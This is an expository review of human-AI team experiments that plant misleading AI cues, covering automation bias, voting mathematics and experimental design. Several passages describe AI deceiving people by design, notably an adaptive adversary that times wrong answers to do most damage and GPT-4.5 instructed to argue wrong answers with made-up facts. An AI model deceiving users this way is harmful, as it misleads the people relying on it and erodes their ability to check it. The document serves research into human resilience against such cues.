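# Human-AI Team Deception Experiments: How Misleading AI Cues Are Designed and Where Team Safeguards Fail

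## What it means to test a team with a misleading AI cue

In human-AI team deception experiments, people make decisions with the help of an AI whose output the researcher has deliberately made wrong some of the time, without telling them when. The researcher then counts how often people adopt the wrong output as their decision. Organisations worried about unreliable AI often leave the final decision to a person, but as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, people who over-rely on a system lose much of their ability to control it. A team could be a stronger check than one person, depending on how its members handle the AI's error before they decide.

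*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) uses a virtual-reality drone surveillance task. An operator in a headset looks down on dim countryside. When an object appears, a coloured frame called the reticle appears over it. The frame is red if the AI classes the object as a target and blue if it does not. The operator has two and a half seconds to press one of two joystick buttons, target or non-target, and then tilts the stick to rate her confidence from 0 to 100. The cue is misleading when, for example, the object is a target but the frame is blue.

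Suppose she presses non-target, with a confidence of 80. Seven other people passed the same object and saw the same blue frame, and four of them also pressed non-target. Under a majority vote, the eight-person team misses the target because five people repeated the AI's one error and each of their responses counted as a separate vote.

The blue frame is a *misleading cue*, an AI output that the experimenter has arranged to be wrong, or to favour a chosen option, without telling participants when. A *wrong-cue trial* is one decision on which the AI's output is wrong. If the operator pressed non-target because the frame was blue, she showed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The five wrong votes are a *correlated error*, a set of mistakes by several team members that share a cause. The majority vote is an *aggregation rule*, which turns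 members' answers into one team answer. Another aggregation rule is a vote weighted by confidence, in which the operator's 80 would count for more than a colleague's 30.

Those eight people never met, because Baker and colleagues tested participants one at a time and computed the team decisions afterwards. This is a *calculated team*. In an *interacting team*, members communicate before or while they decide. Nobody in a calculated team can tell the others that the frame looks wrong or persuade them to believe it, so applying a result from one kind of team to the other requires further evidence.

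### Four things that go by the name of deception

Baker and colleagues use "deception" in their title and describe the AI as deceptive, but they told participants that the AI was not perfect and that the final judgement was up to them. The reticle also had no purpose of its own. In this literature, "deception" covers at least four arrangements, which are worth distinguishing because a study can have one without the others.

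In the simplest design, the experimenter plants an AI error, such as the blue frame over a target. Skitka describes more of these errors in *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight monitoring. She warned participants that their automated aid could miss events or give faulty information and then arranged for it to do both, so she planted errors without telling participants a false story.

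A false story is a claim to participants that the researcher knows is untrue. An experimenter might say that an adviser is 95% accurate when it is right half the time, or a hidden person might play the AI, a method called *Wizard of Oz*. The story can be false even when every cue is accurate, since the hidden person might give only correct answers.

Some studies are borderline cases of deception. In the trauma-care experiment of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians watched short simulated cases and judged whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The researchers truthfully said that the decision support could occasionally make mistakes, but did not disclose its accuracy. They also described the recommendations as coming from an AI, though they had set them from the known answer to each case and reversed some. The researchers seem to have been candid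 that the advice could be wrong but not fully open about where it came from.

Researchers can also instruct an AI to promote one product or answer while participants believe it is a neutral assistant. Such an AI can mislead them even if everything it says is true, by leaving out facts that support the other options. The definition of a misleading cue therefore has to include outputs that favour an option the researcher chose.

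Finally, the AI may choose when to mislead the team. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), teams of three people played a trivia game with an AI assistant. In the later rounds, a learning algorithm used the record of who had been right so far to decide whether the assistant should answer correctly or wrongly. An AI that uses a team's past behaviour in this way is an *adaptive adversary*. The experimenters set the aim and the method, and the algorithm controlled only the timing. The players knew that they had to form an opinion of the assistant, but not that it was working against them.

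How much the researchers must explain afterward also depends on what participants believed during the session. *Debriefing* means telling participants after the session what the researchers hid from them and why. The word is also used more loosely. In the trauma-care study, the "debriefing questions" were a closing questionnaire in which clinicians ranked the displays and estimated the system's accuracy.

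### Why researchers plant errors

Researchers plant wrong advice in experiments because a real AI may err too rarely for them to study how people respond. If an adviser errs at random once in a hundred decisions, a participant who makes fifty decisions has about a 60% chance of never seeing an error, and she would need about three hundred decisions, on average, to see three. The trauma-care researchers made three of their twelve recommendations wrong. They wanted enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance, but not so much that clinicians would stop trusting the system.

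Real AI errors also cluster in the hardest cases. The model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases, which physicians presumably find difficult too. When a physician follows poor advice on such a case and chooses badly, the advice may have misled her, or she may have made the same choice without it. To see how physicians did alone, the researchers withheld the advice on one randomly selected case per participant. Bad choices were also hard to identify. The participants picked an average of 7.7 different treatments per case from 14 to 16 options, so the researchers relied on a panel of five sepsis experts who had scored every option in advance.

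*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes two general sources of error. A hard task weakens the evidence a person has, while a wrong recommendation can put a persuasive falsehood in front of someone who has already formed a view. The final answer alone does not reveal which of the two caused the mistake.

This limits what can be read from the most natural measure, the *follow rate*, which is the share of wrong-cue trials on which a person or team adopts the AI's wrong answer. Suppose someone faces twenty wrong-cue trials with two options each and ends up with the AI's answer on twelve. Her follow rate is 60%. But suppose she also gave an answer before seeing any advice, and eight of those twenty were already wrong. Liu's measures separate the two. On the trials where the AI is wrong, $B^-$ is accuracy before the advice, $CP^-$ is accuracy after it,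 and the change is

$$\Delta^- = CP^- - B^-$$

Here $B^-$ is 0.6, $CP^-$ is 0.4 and $\Delta^-$ is −0.2. The advice reduced her correct answers by a net four out of twenty trials, much less than one would expect from the follow rate. In the drone task, the frame appears with the object, so there is no earlier answer to subtract, and a researcher has to estimate the cue's effect by comparing trials or conditions.

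A low follow rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Someone who ignores the AI will score well on wrong-cue trials but lose all the benefit of correct advice. Liu found signs of this trade-off in data from an art task, where participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. Results from wrong-cue trials alone therefore can't distinguish good judgement from ignoring the AI.

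Planting errors lets the experimenter decide how many there are, where they fall and what kind they are. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a simulated AI that the researchers chose for this control. When it erred, it generally recommended the mistake people were already inclined to make, which was the option ranked highest by a model of human choices. The trauma-care researchers similarly put their wrong recommendations on borderline cases so that the mistakes would look realistic. But people also get borderline cases wrong without AI advice, so planting errors there does not fully separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the case, as it was supposed to. It is still an improvement, because the experimenter can control and measure that difficulty.

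Researchers can also show people real errors from deployed models, instead of simulating an adviser or waiting for a real one to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists how earlier studies introduced errors, including a trivia study that used confident wrong output from deployed language models and a maze study that used simulated advice. The maze study counted how often people accepted a wrong prediction, while the trivia study recorded whether people took the model's answer or looked the matter up themselves. Looking something up is an attempt to catch an error, but it can still lead to a wrong answer.

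### Omission and commission errors

The vocabulary for these mistakes comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues as seminal. In that study, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Mosier and Skitka then studied the problem together through the 1990s, and a 1998 paper by Mosier's group defined automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

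Skitka divides those errors into two types. People make an *omission error* when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a *commission error* when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In her flight task, a participant makes an omission error by doing nothing when a gauge drifts into its red zone and the aid gives no alert. A participant makes a commission error by pressing the button when the aid announces that a gauge is in the red but the gauge plainly reads normal. Skitka planted six opportunities for each type of error among a hundred events. She counted an omission only if the participant made no response, since even a wrong button press showed that the person had noticed something.

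The operator in the drone trial overlooked a target, but by Skitka's definition she committed an error of commission, because she acted on the AI's verdict, the blue frame. An error of omission requires an aid that stays silent when it should have given an alert. Experiments in which the AI answers every question therefore measure only commission errors, and they provide little evidence about the problems that people miss when no alert comes.

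Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was available. Skitka met this condition by telling participants that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A trivia player who has never heard of the subject has nothing to check the AI against, so if she follows it into a wrong answer, it is doubtful that her error counts as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate *weak* automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from *strong* automation bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. A reminder to check the gauge ought to help an operator who never looked at it much more than one who looked and still believed the machine.

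A related concept is *complacency*, which, according to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, into a single model.

### The safeguards a team is supposed to supply

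A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop a wrong AI output from becoming a wrong team decision. Teams are supposed to provide six: independent judgement, voting, expressed confidence, discussion, a second checker, and learning whom to trust. Experimenters have tested each one with wrong cues.

Several of the others depend on independent judgement. Baker and colleagues note that a group's statistical advantage over its members depends on their judging independently, and that a flawed AI that everyone consults removes that independence. Members' independence depends largely on when the cue arrives. The drone operator never sees the object without its coloured frame. In the trivia game of Musaffar and colleagues, each player answers alone and rates their confidence before the AI's answer appears, so the team begins the round with three opinions that the AI's answer in that round has not influenced.

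Voting should let the members who saw correctly outvote those the cue misled, provided that the misled are a minority. When at least half the team is misled, expressed confidence should help if people who are just going along with the machine report that they are unsure, but it is doubtful that they will. Baker and colleagues draw on research that treats confidence as a separate estimate of how good one's decision was, which can be wrong independently of the decision, so a misleading cue may also make people confident in their wrong answers.

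In a discussion, unlike a vote, one person who noticed the discrepancy can point it out to the rest, but they can also talk that person out of it. A second checker gives a team a second chance to see a problem on the same gauges, and Skitka adds that people often work harder in company. But she also notes that other people distract, and that individuals tend to put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task, which psychologists call social loafing.

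Learning whom to trust takes time and feedback. In every round, Musaffar and colleagues had players divide "influence points" among their teammates and the AI. They scored the team by the points given to whoever was right, then revealed the correct answer. An assistant that keeps giving wrong answers should therefore lose influence. An adaptive adversary can slow that loss by answering correctly in some rounds and saving its wrong answers for rounds where they will do the most damage.

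## Why one wrong cue can defeat a majority vote

The usual argument for voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose that $n$ people ($n$ odd) each choose between two options, and that each chooses correctly with probability $p$. If their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely, the probability that the majority is right is

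$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ people are right. When $p$ is above one half, $P_n(p)$ rises and approaches 1 as the team grows, a result called *Condorcet's jury theorem*. If each person is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time in a team of five and 99.6% of the time in a team of fifteen.

The theorem needs both conditions. If $p$ is below one half, adding people makes the majority less accurate. If errors aren't independent, the formula no longer applies. In the extreme case, five people who always make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one.

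A secret ballot doesn't guarantee that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make correlated errors because they share evidence, training or surroundings. The drone operators worked separately, but they all saw the same blue frame.

### Five people and one AI

Suppose the five people now receive a recommendation from an AI that is right on 90% of trials. On each trial, each person has a 50% chance of copying the AI and otherwise uses her own judgement. For simplicity, assume that people decide independently whether to copy, and that they are equally likely to copy the AI whether it is right or wrong. Assume also that their own judgement is right 80% of the time even when the AI is wrong, so the AI's errors aren't concentrated in cases people find harder.

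On a wrong-cue trial, a person can be right only if she ignores the AI and then judges correctly, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The probability that a majority of five is right is $P_5(0.4)$, or 31.7%, which is lower than that of any one member.

When the AI is right, a person is right if she copies it or if she judges correctly alone, which comes to 90%, and the majority is right 99.1% of the time. Over all trials, the results are

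$$\text{individual: } 0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 85\%$$

$$\text{majority: } 0.9 \times 99.1\% + 0.1 \times 31.7\% = 92.4\%$$

The AI raises each person's accuracy from 80% to 85% but lowers the team's from 94.2% to 92.4%. A researcher who measured only individuals would conclude that the AI helps. Voting is still more accurate than relying on one person, but about nine in ten of the team's errors now occur in the 10% of trials where the AI is wrong.

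Which of Condorcet's conditions fails depends on which trials are counted. Over all trials, each person does well above chance, but their errors are correlated because the same AI causes many of them. On wrong-cue trials alone, the errors are independent because each person decides separately whether to copy the AI, but each person does worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension between the two conditions. Independence is plausible only if the shared causes are held fixed, and in some cases those causes lead most people to the wrong answer.

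### How much copying it takes

Let $f$ be the *copying rate*, the probability that a person takes the AI's answer without using her own judgement. On a wrong-cue trial she is right with probability $(1-f)p$. Voting makes matters worse when this is below one half:

$$(1-f)\,p < \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

The threshold is 37.5% when $p$ is 0.8, about 17% when people are right only 60% of the time, and 50% even when they never err on their own. More skilled members therefore help, but skill cannot protect a team whose members copy a wrong answer more than half the time.

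The follow rate is higher than the copying rate because it also counts people who reach the AI's wrong answer unaided. In the example, people copy on 50% of wrong-cue trials but give the AI's answer on 60%. With two options, a copying rate at the threshold produces a measured follow rate of 50%, whatever $p$ is.

Voting theorists have studied the same problem with an "opinion leader" in the AI's place. The leader doesn't vote, but each voter adopts the leader's choice with a fixed probability. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) traces the model to Boland, Proschan and Tong, who in 1989 assumed that the leader was exactly as accurate as the voters. Spiekermann and Goodin (2012) dropped that assumption in *Courts of many minds* and found a threshold beyond which large groups stop being reliable.

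Karge also extends this result to more than two options. Let $\Delta$ be the margin by which people who judge alone favour the right answer over its closest rival. If the copying rate is below $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$, a large enough group will almost certainly choose correctly, however bad the leader is. With two options and 80% accuracy, $\Delta$ is 0.6 and the limit is again 37.5%. With four options, if half the people would pick the right answer alone and the rest would split evenly, $\Delta$ is one third and the limit falls to 25%.

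The best copying rate for one person is also not the best for her team. Someone working alone should copy this AI every time, because it is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time. If all five people did so, the team would be right 90% of the time, less often than without the AI. If each copied it only a quarter of the time, each would be right 82.5% of the time, but the majority would be right 94.4% of the time, slightly more often than without the AI.

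### When people copy on the same trials

So far, we have assumed that each member decides separately whether to copy the AI. But members may tend to copy on the same trials, because some wrong answers look more plausible than others and some trials leave everyone too rushed to check. Suppose, at the extreme, that all members copy the AI on a random half of trials and none copies it on the other half. This changes the team's results without changing any member's copying rate or accuracy.

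| Team size | No AI | Wrong-cue trials, independent copying | Wrong-cue trials, clustered copying | All trials, independent copying | All trials, clustered copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 44.8% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 47.1% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 21.3% | 49.8% | 92.1% | 94.8% |
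| Very large | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 95% |

With independent copying at this rate, a larger team is more likely to get wrong-cue trials wrong. Its overall accuracy peaks at seven members and then falls towards 90%, the accuracy of the AI alone. With clustered copying, extra members help on trials where people think for themselves but not on trials where everyone copies, so the team's accuracy on wrong-cue trials can't rise above 50%.

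Biologists found the peak in models of animal groups, as the title of Kao and Couzin (2014), *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, suggests. In *The wisdom of stalemates*, Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020) describe a model in which each animal uses either its own cue or one shared by the whole group. If the animals use their own cues too rarely, a vote by a very large group is only as accurate as the shared cue. Their threshold is the one above, expressed as the chance of not copying.

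One might hope to summarise all this with a single correlation between members' errors. In the opinion-leader model, where people copy independently, Karge derives it as

$$\rho = \frac{f^2\, a(1-a)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the leader's accuracy and $\mu$ is a voter's accuracy after any copying. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, this reduces to $f^2$. In the five-person example, $a$ is 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.85, so $\rho$ is only about 0.18. Under clustered copying the correlation is about 0.37, twice as high, yet a large team does better. So the correlation alone doesn't determine what voting will do, and an experimenter also needs to know how the errors fall across trials.

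The pattern of errors also matters for rules that let a team decline to decide. Winklmayr and colleagues found that groups became more accurate when they could end in a stalemate, because opinions split more evenly when the shared cue was wrong. Under a simple version of this rule, a five-person team acts only if at least four people agree and refers other cases elsewhere. With independent copying, this reduces wrong decisions from 7.6% of all trials to 3.4%, while the team refers 13% of trials. The rule is worthwhile if referrals have little downside, and Winklmayr and colleagues did assume at first that stalemates had almost none. But it doesn't prevent errors on trials where all five people copied the same wrong answer, because the team looks unanimous.

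Adding more AIs doesn't necessarily restore independence either. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. All 14 would be wrong together about five times in a hundred million if their errors were independent, but about five times in ten thousand if their errors had a correlation of 0.2. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. At most of those correlations, a committee of models that are each right 80% of the time would still have between 21% and 90% of a single model's error rate, however large the committee grew.

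### When confidence can rescue the vote

A vote weighted by confidence could let a well-informed minority win. Suppose two of the five people are right on a wrong-cue trial and three give the AI's wrong answer. If the two report a confidence of 90 and the three report 50, the right answer wins 180 to 150. But if the two report 80 and the three report 60, the right answer loses 180 to 160, even though the people who were right were more confident. When 40% of people are right, their average confidence has to be more than one and a half times that of the others for the right answer to win.

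For confidence-weighted voting to work, confidence has to track accuracy quite closely, particularly on wrong-cue trials. It could easily fail there while looking reliable overall. When the AI is right 90% of the time, people who agree with it are usually right, so on most trials it is reasonable for them to feel more confident after seeing it agree. On a wrong-cue trial, that added confidence gives extra weight to the wrong votes, and if the effect is strong enough, the weighted vote does worse than a simple majority. In the drone task, Baker and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy on wrong-cue trials ($r$ = 0.158), although weighting by confidence still did better than a simple majority.

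### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also become overconfident because they mistake repetition for confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of the test results in front of her. She treats the recommendation as separate evidence and so counts the results twice. Economists call this error *correlation neglect*.

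The same MIT-led group developed the idea further in a paper that MIT publicised in November 2026. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model one person who has one AI adviser and must choose between two options. Each holds a number of pieces of evidence. The person's evidence adds up to a score $\ell_H$, which measures how strongly it favours one option over the other, and the AI's adds up to $\ell_A$. The *overlap* $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who neglects the overlap completely decides by the sign of

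$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A$$

where $\beta$ is her trust in the AI. A value of 1 means that she gives its evidence full weight.

Suppose a physician has ten equally informative pieces of evidence and is right 80% of the time alone. The AI has five pieces, four of which she already has, so the overlap $\lambda$ is 0.8. If she counted each piece once, she would be right 81.1% of the time. If she trusts the AI fully ($\beta = 1$) and neglects the overlap, she counts four pieces twice and is right 79.7% of the time, slightly less than without the AI. Kong and colleagues show that an AI harms a person who neglects overlap when $\lambda$ is above $1-\beta/2$ and the AI's capability, measured here by its amount of evidence, is less than $(\beta+2\lambda-2)/\beta$ times the person's. In this example the limit is 0.6, and the AI has 0.5 times as much evidence as the physician.

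The harm is small. By the same formulas, even if a physician fully trusts an AI whose evidence completely overlaps with hers, her accuracy can't fall from 80% to below about 78.6%. In the paper's main theorem, the assisted person never performs worse than both the AI and the person working alone. A more capable AI does more harm only up to a point, after which its new evidence outweighs the double counting. The press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), overstates the result by claiming that high overlap and neglect make the pair perform worse than either would alone, and that a more capable AI makes the damage worse.

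The data also give little sign that double counting does much harm in practice. Kong and colleagues reanalysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The AI raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. The reanalysis ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't estimate precisely how aware of it they were. It put trust at 0.285, meaning people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, ignoring the overlap completely would do harm only if the overlap were above about 0.86, and the highest in any subject was about 0.20, in mathematics.

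A majority vote also counts the same evidence more than once when several members copy the AI, even if each member weighed its advice sensibly. Kong and colleagues did not study voting teams or planted errors, but they also found that lower trust can protect a person who double-counts, just as copying the AI less often helped the five-person team above.

### What depends on how people behave

These models assume a fixed copying rate, and their results are sensitive to that rate and to whether people copy right and wrong answers equally often. If the five people copied right answers half the time but wrong ones only a quarter of the time, the majority would be right 96.1% of the time, and the AI would help the team after all. People could copy this selectively if wrong answers tended to look odd, but an experimenter who plants plausible errors makes that harder.

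Theory cannot settle whether discussion before the vote would make team members copy the wrong cue less often or make them more likely to copy it on the same trials. Tests of people working separately can measure how often they copy and whether they do so on the same trials, but only tests of interacting teams can show how discussion changes this.

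## How a misleading cue and its controls are designed

The copying rate is an input to those models, but a researcher has to measure it, and her result depends on how she designs the cue. Almost nobody will copy an absurd error, but if the AI makes mistakes that people make anyway, almost everybody will seem to copy them. She also has to choose her comparison groups carefully, because a team working with an AI can do badly for reasons unrelated to the AI's errors.

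### Where the wrong output comes from

The simplest source of cues is a script, which gives everyone the same cue. In the drone task, every participant saw the same colour over the same object, which let Baker and colleagues combine the answers of people who had never met. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, played recorded hints at fixed intervals to teams who were solving a puzzle over video. But a scripted AI can't reply, so it can't persuade someone who doubts it, and a team can't expose it by asking how it reached its answer.

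In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a hidden person plays the part of the AI. This lets researchers test an AI that doesn't exist yet while controlling what participants hear. Kelley, who named the method, used it in 1983 to simulate a calendar that understood typed English, according to *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024). *Researching interactions between humans and machines* lists the method's drawbacks. Sessions take a lot of work, so samples tend to be small. Participants may also come away with false ideas of what machines can do, and the conversation is still partly between two humans.

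Wizards also differ from one another. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) used five hired customer-support professionals to play a chatbot. The wizards received feedback on practice conversations and worked in a randomly chosen condition for each new participant, without ever being told which one. A misleading-cue experiment can copy most of these controls, but a wizard who has to give a wrong answer will usually know it is wrong.

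That knowledge is a problem because people are bad at imitating a machine's mistakes. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, asked ten design students to play the image-recognition system of a smart kitchen counter. For each ingredient in a video, the student chose either the right label or one of several wrong ones. When the target accuracy was 50%, the students averaged 59%, and they were hesitant to make errors at first. They mostly chose errors a person might make, such as mistaking salt for sugar. They also gave higher confidence scores to their correct answers, whereas a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong. Ten students is a small sample, but a wizard who sounds less sure when she lies would give participants a clue that a real AI might not. Researchers could avoid this by scripting the wrong answers and their stated confidence, and letting the wizard improvise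 only the rest.

Real errors from a deployed model already read like fluent machine output, and researchers don't have to invent them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* includes a study in which members of the public used language models as medical assistants on ten clinical scenarios, with whatever errors the models happened to make. A researcher who wants more control can save the wrong answers and show them to every participant as fixed text, but participants then can't converse with the model.

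Researchers can also give a live model hidden instructions, so that participants can converse with the source of the misleading cue. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, assigned OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a right or wrong answer and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as possible, making up facts if necessary. Participants could question it for up to five minutes. The strength of the cue varied because no two participants read the same arguments and some wrong positions were hard to defend coherently. OpenAI has since retired the model, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, although the researchers published the transcripts. In a later experiment, they added a control that gave only the AI's answer, with no conversation, so that comparing the two conditions would measure the effect of the conversation.

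With an adaptive adversary, the researcher also gives up control of the timing. The number and placement of wrong answers become results of the experiment and differ between teams. To deal with this, Musaffar and colleagues ran ten rounds with an assistant that was right 75% of the time, then let the algorithm take over for fifteen rounds and compared the scores. But a team's score could also change because players tire or get to know each other. A second set of teams whose assistant stayed at 75% accuracy throughout would separate these effects from those of the attack.

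### How plausible the error is

Jansen and Colombo borrow a classification of machine errors. In a *similarity error*, the wrong answer is related to the right one, as when a system labels sugar as salt. In a *wild error*, the wrong answer has no apparent relation to the right one, as when sugar is labeled as a carrot. The system may also pick out the wrong part of its input, such as a face in the background of a photo, or give no answer. The students expected wild errors to damage trust more than similarity errors, which seems right, but the experiment didn't test this on users.

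A wild error mostly tests whether people are paying attention, and it may put them on their guard for the rest of the session. A similarity error is a harder test, but people may make the same mistake without any AI. Pretesting the questions on people who see no AI shows how often that happens. Jones and colleagues pretested 30 two-option questions on 90 students, and on one question only 19% were right. If an AI gave the wrong answer to that question, about 81% of similar students would appear to follow it even if they all ignored it.

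A pretest can also cover the wrong answers. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the well-known one about the price of a bat and a ball. Before attributing any answers to ChatGPT, they showed the answers without a source to 35 people, who accepted 38% of the tempting wrong answers in one set of puzzles and 35% in the other. The two sets were therefore about equally convincing, and the figures are a baseline for how convincing the errors are on their own.

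Changing the number of errors in a cue can also change how plausible the cue is. In *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, the researchers edited a shopping chatbot's output to include either two or six false statements. The six included a cooker with a capacity of 16 litres instead of 1.6, and a claim that it was "huge in size but suitable for use in a small room". Shoppers who reacted more strongly to six errors might have been reacting to a single implausible error rather than to the number of errors.

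### How many errors, and when

Every researcher faces the same trade-off as the trauma-care researchers when deciding in how many trials the AI should be wrong. If it is wrong often, participants learn that it is unreliable and the experiment measures how people treat an AI they already distrust, but if it is wrong only rarely, there is little data on how they respond to its errors.

Studies differ widely in how often the cue is wrong. The accuracies that Baker and colleagues report imply that about one cue in six was wrong, or about 25 of the 150 trials in dim light. Jones and colleagues made the assistant wrong on none, half or all of the first four questions. When it was wrong half the time and participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, its success rate in changing their minds fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth, so distrust can build up within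 a few trials.

This learning seems to need feedback. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without revealing the answers, participants kept believing an assistant that was always wrong. A researcher can therefore plant more errors by withholding the answers until the end. This is realistic for medical or financial advice, where people may not learn for months whether the advice was good, but the experiment then cannot test whether a team can learn whom to trust.

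She can also spread the wrong trials over more people. Suppose that people follow the AI on half of wrong-cue trials on average, and that their individual follow rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With $N$ people and $m$ wrong-cue trials each, the standard error of the average follow rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 + 0.21/m}{N}}$$

where 0.04 is the variance between people and 0.21 is the average variance from trial to trial within one person. With 12 people and 25 wrong trials each, the standard error is 6.4 points. With 100 people and three wrong trials each, the total number of wrong trials is the same, but the standard error is 3.3 points. Giving all 100 people 25 wrong trials would lower it only to 2.2 points, and by then many of them might have stopped trusting the AI. Recruiting more people is usually the better choice, if the researcher can afford it. Three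 trials still say very little about any particular person.

The position of the first error matters because it affects every trial after it. In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when following the AI had made participants less accurate, they trusted it less on the next item and tended to do worse on that item too. An error on the first trial therefore makes the team suspicious from the start, while an error after thirty correct answers tests a team that has had good reason to trust the AI. Both are valid tests of different situations. Randomizing the position of the first error, within limits, lets researchers estimate its effect. They should also report the first wrong-cue trial separately, since it is the only one that earlier planted errors can't have affected.

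### Before or after people judge for themselves

Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's output gives the researcher a baseline. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, so this order could make a team look more resistant to misleading cues than it would be at work. Showing the cue first, as in the drone task, provides no such baseline but is closer to how people use an alarm or a highlighted scan.

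Jones and colleagues chose something in between. Participants answered all 30 questions at the start and only later discussed five of them with the AI, so they were less likely to have each answer fresh in mind. But the researchers used the least confident answers for the final test, where average confidence was only 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who was nearly guessing might give a different answer the second time without any advice. To allow for this, they set the chance of switching at

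$$\frac{1-q}{2}$$

where $q$ is the person's confidence in her first answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. At a confidence of 0.21, this comes to about 40%. The assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still won people over 61% of the time in the fifth, about 20 points more than chance. The correction assumes that people's confidence is accurate. If they were overconfident, more of them would have switched by chance. A group that answered the same questions twice without advice would settle the matter.

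### What participants know about the AI

Most researchers give participants some warning. Jones and colleagues told theirs that the adviser "may not always be correct", without saying that it was a language model or that it had instructions to argue for a particular answer. Such a warning probably doesn't put participants on guard enough to ruin the experiment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reviews the effects of general warnings and finds them weak and mixed. In one of the studies it covers, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice whether or not they saw the standard notice that it can make mistakes.

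The same review found that people caught more errors when they had specific information about where an AI tended to fail. Telling participants that the AI makes more errors in poor light is therefore a safeguard, and the researcher needs a comparison group without that information to measure its effect. Telling participants that the AI is "90% accurate" gives them all the same expectation and lets the researcher calculate how much trust would be reasonable. But the figure has to be true of the session, or the researcher is misleading participants about the AI's overall accuracy as well as planting errors.

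### What each comparison group isolates

The natural control is a group that does the task without any AI. If teams with a misleading AI do worse than this group, the misleading cues are not necessarily the cause, as an experiment without any such cues shows.

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. In ten teams, all three members were participants. In twelve others, the speed was controlled by "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice was actually an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice-disguising device. The same person played Alice every time and tried to behave consistently.

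The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings than the all-human teams ($F(1,20) = 23.3$, $p = 0.0001$), although she was an expert and no one had told her to make mistakes. The gap was significant for the smaller rings but not for the largest. Participants who flew with her also moved their controls more and talked less. If Alice had been giving misleading directions, a researcher who compared her teams only with all-human teams would have attributed the whole loss to the directions.

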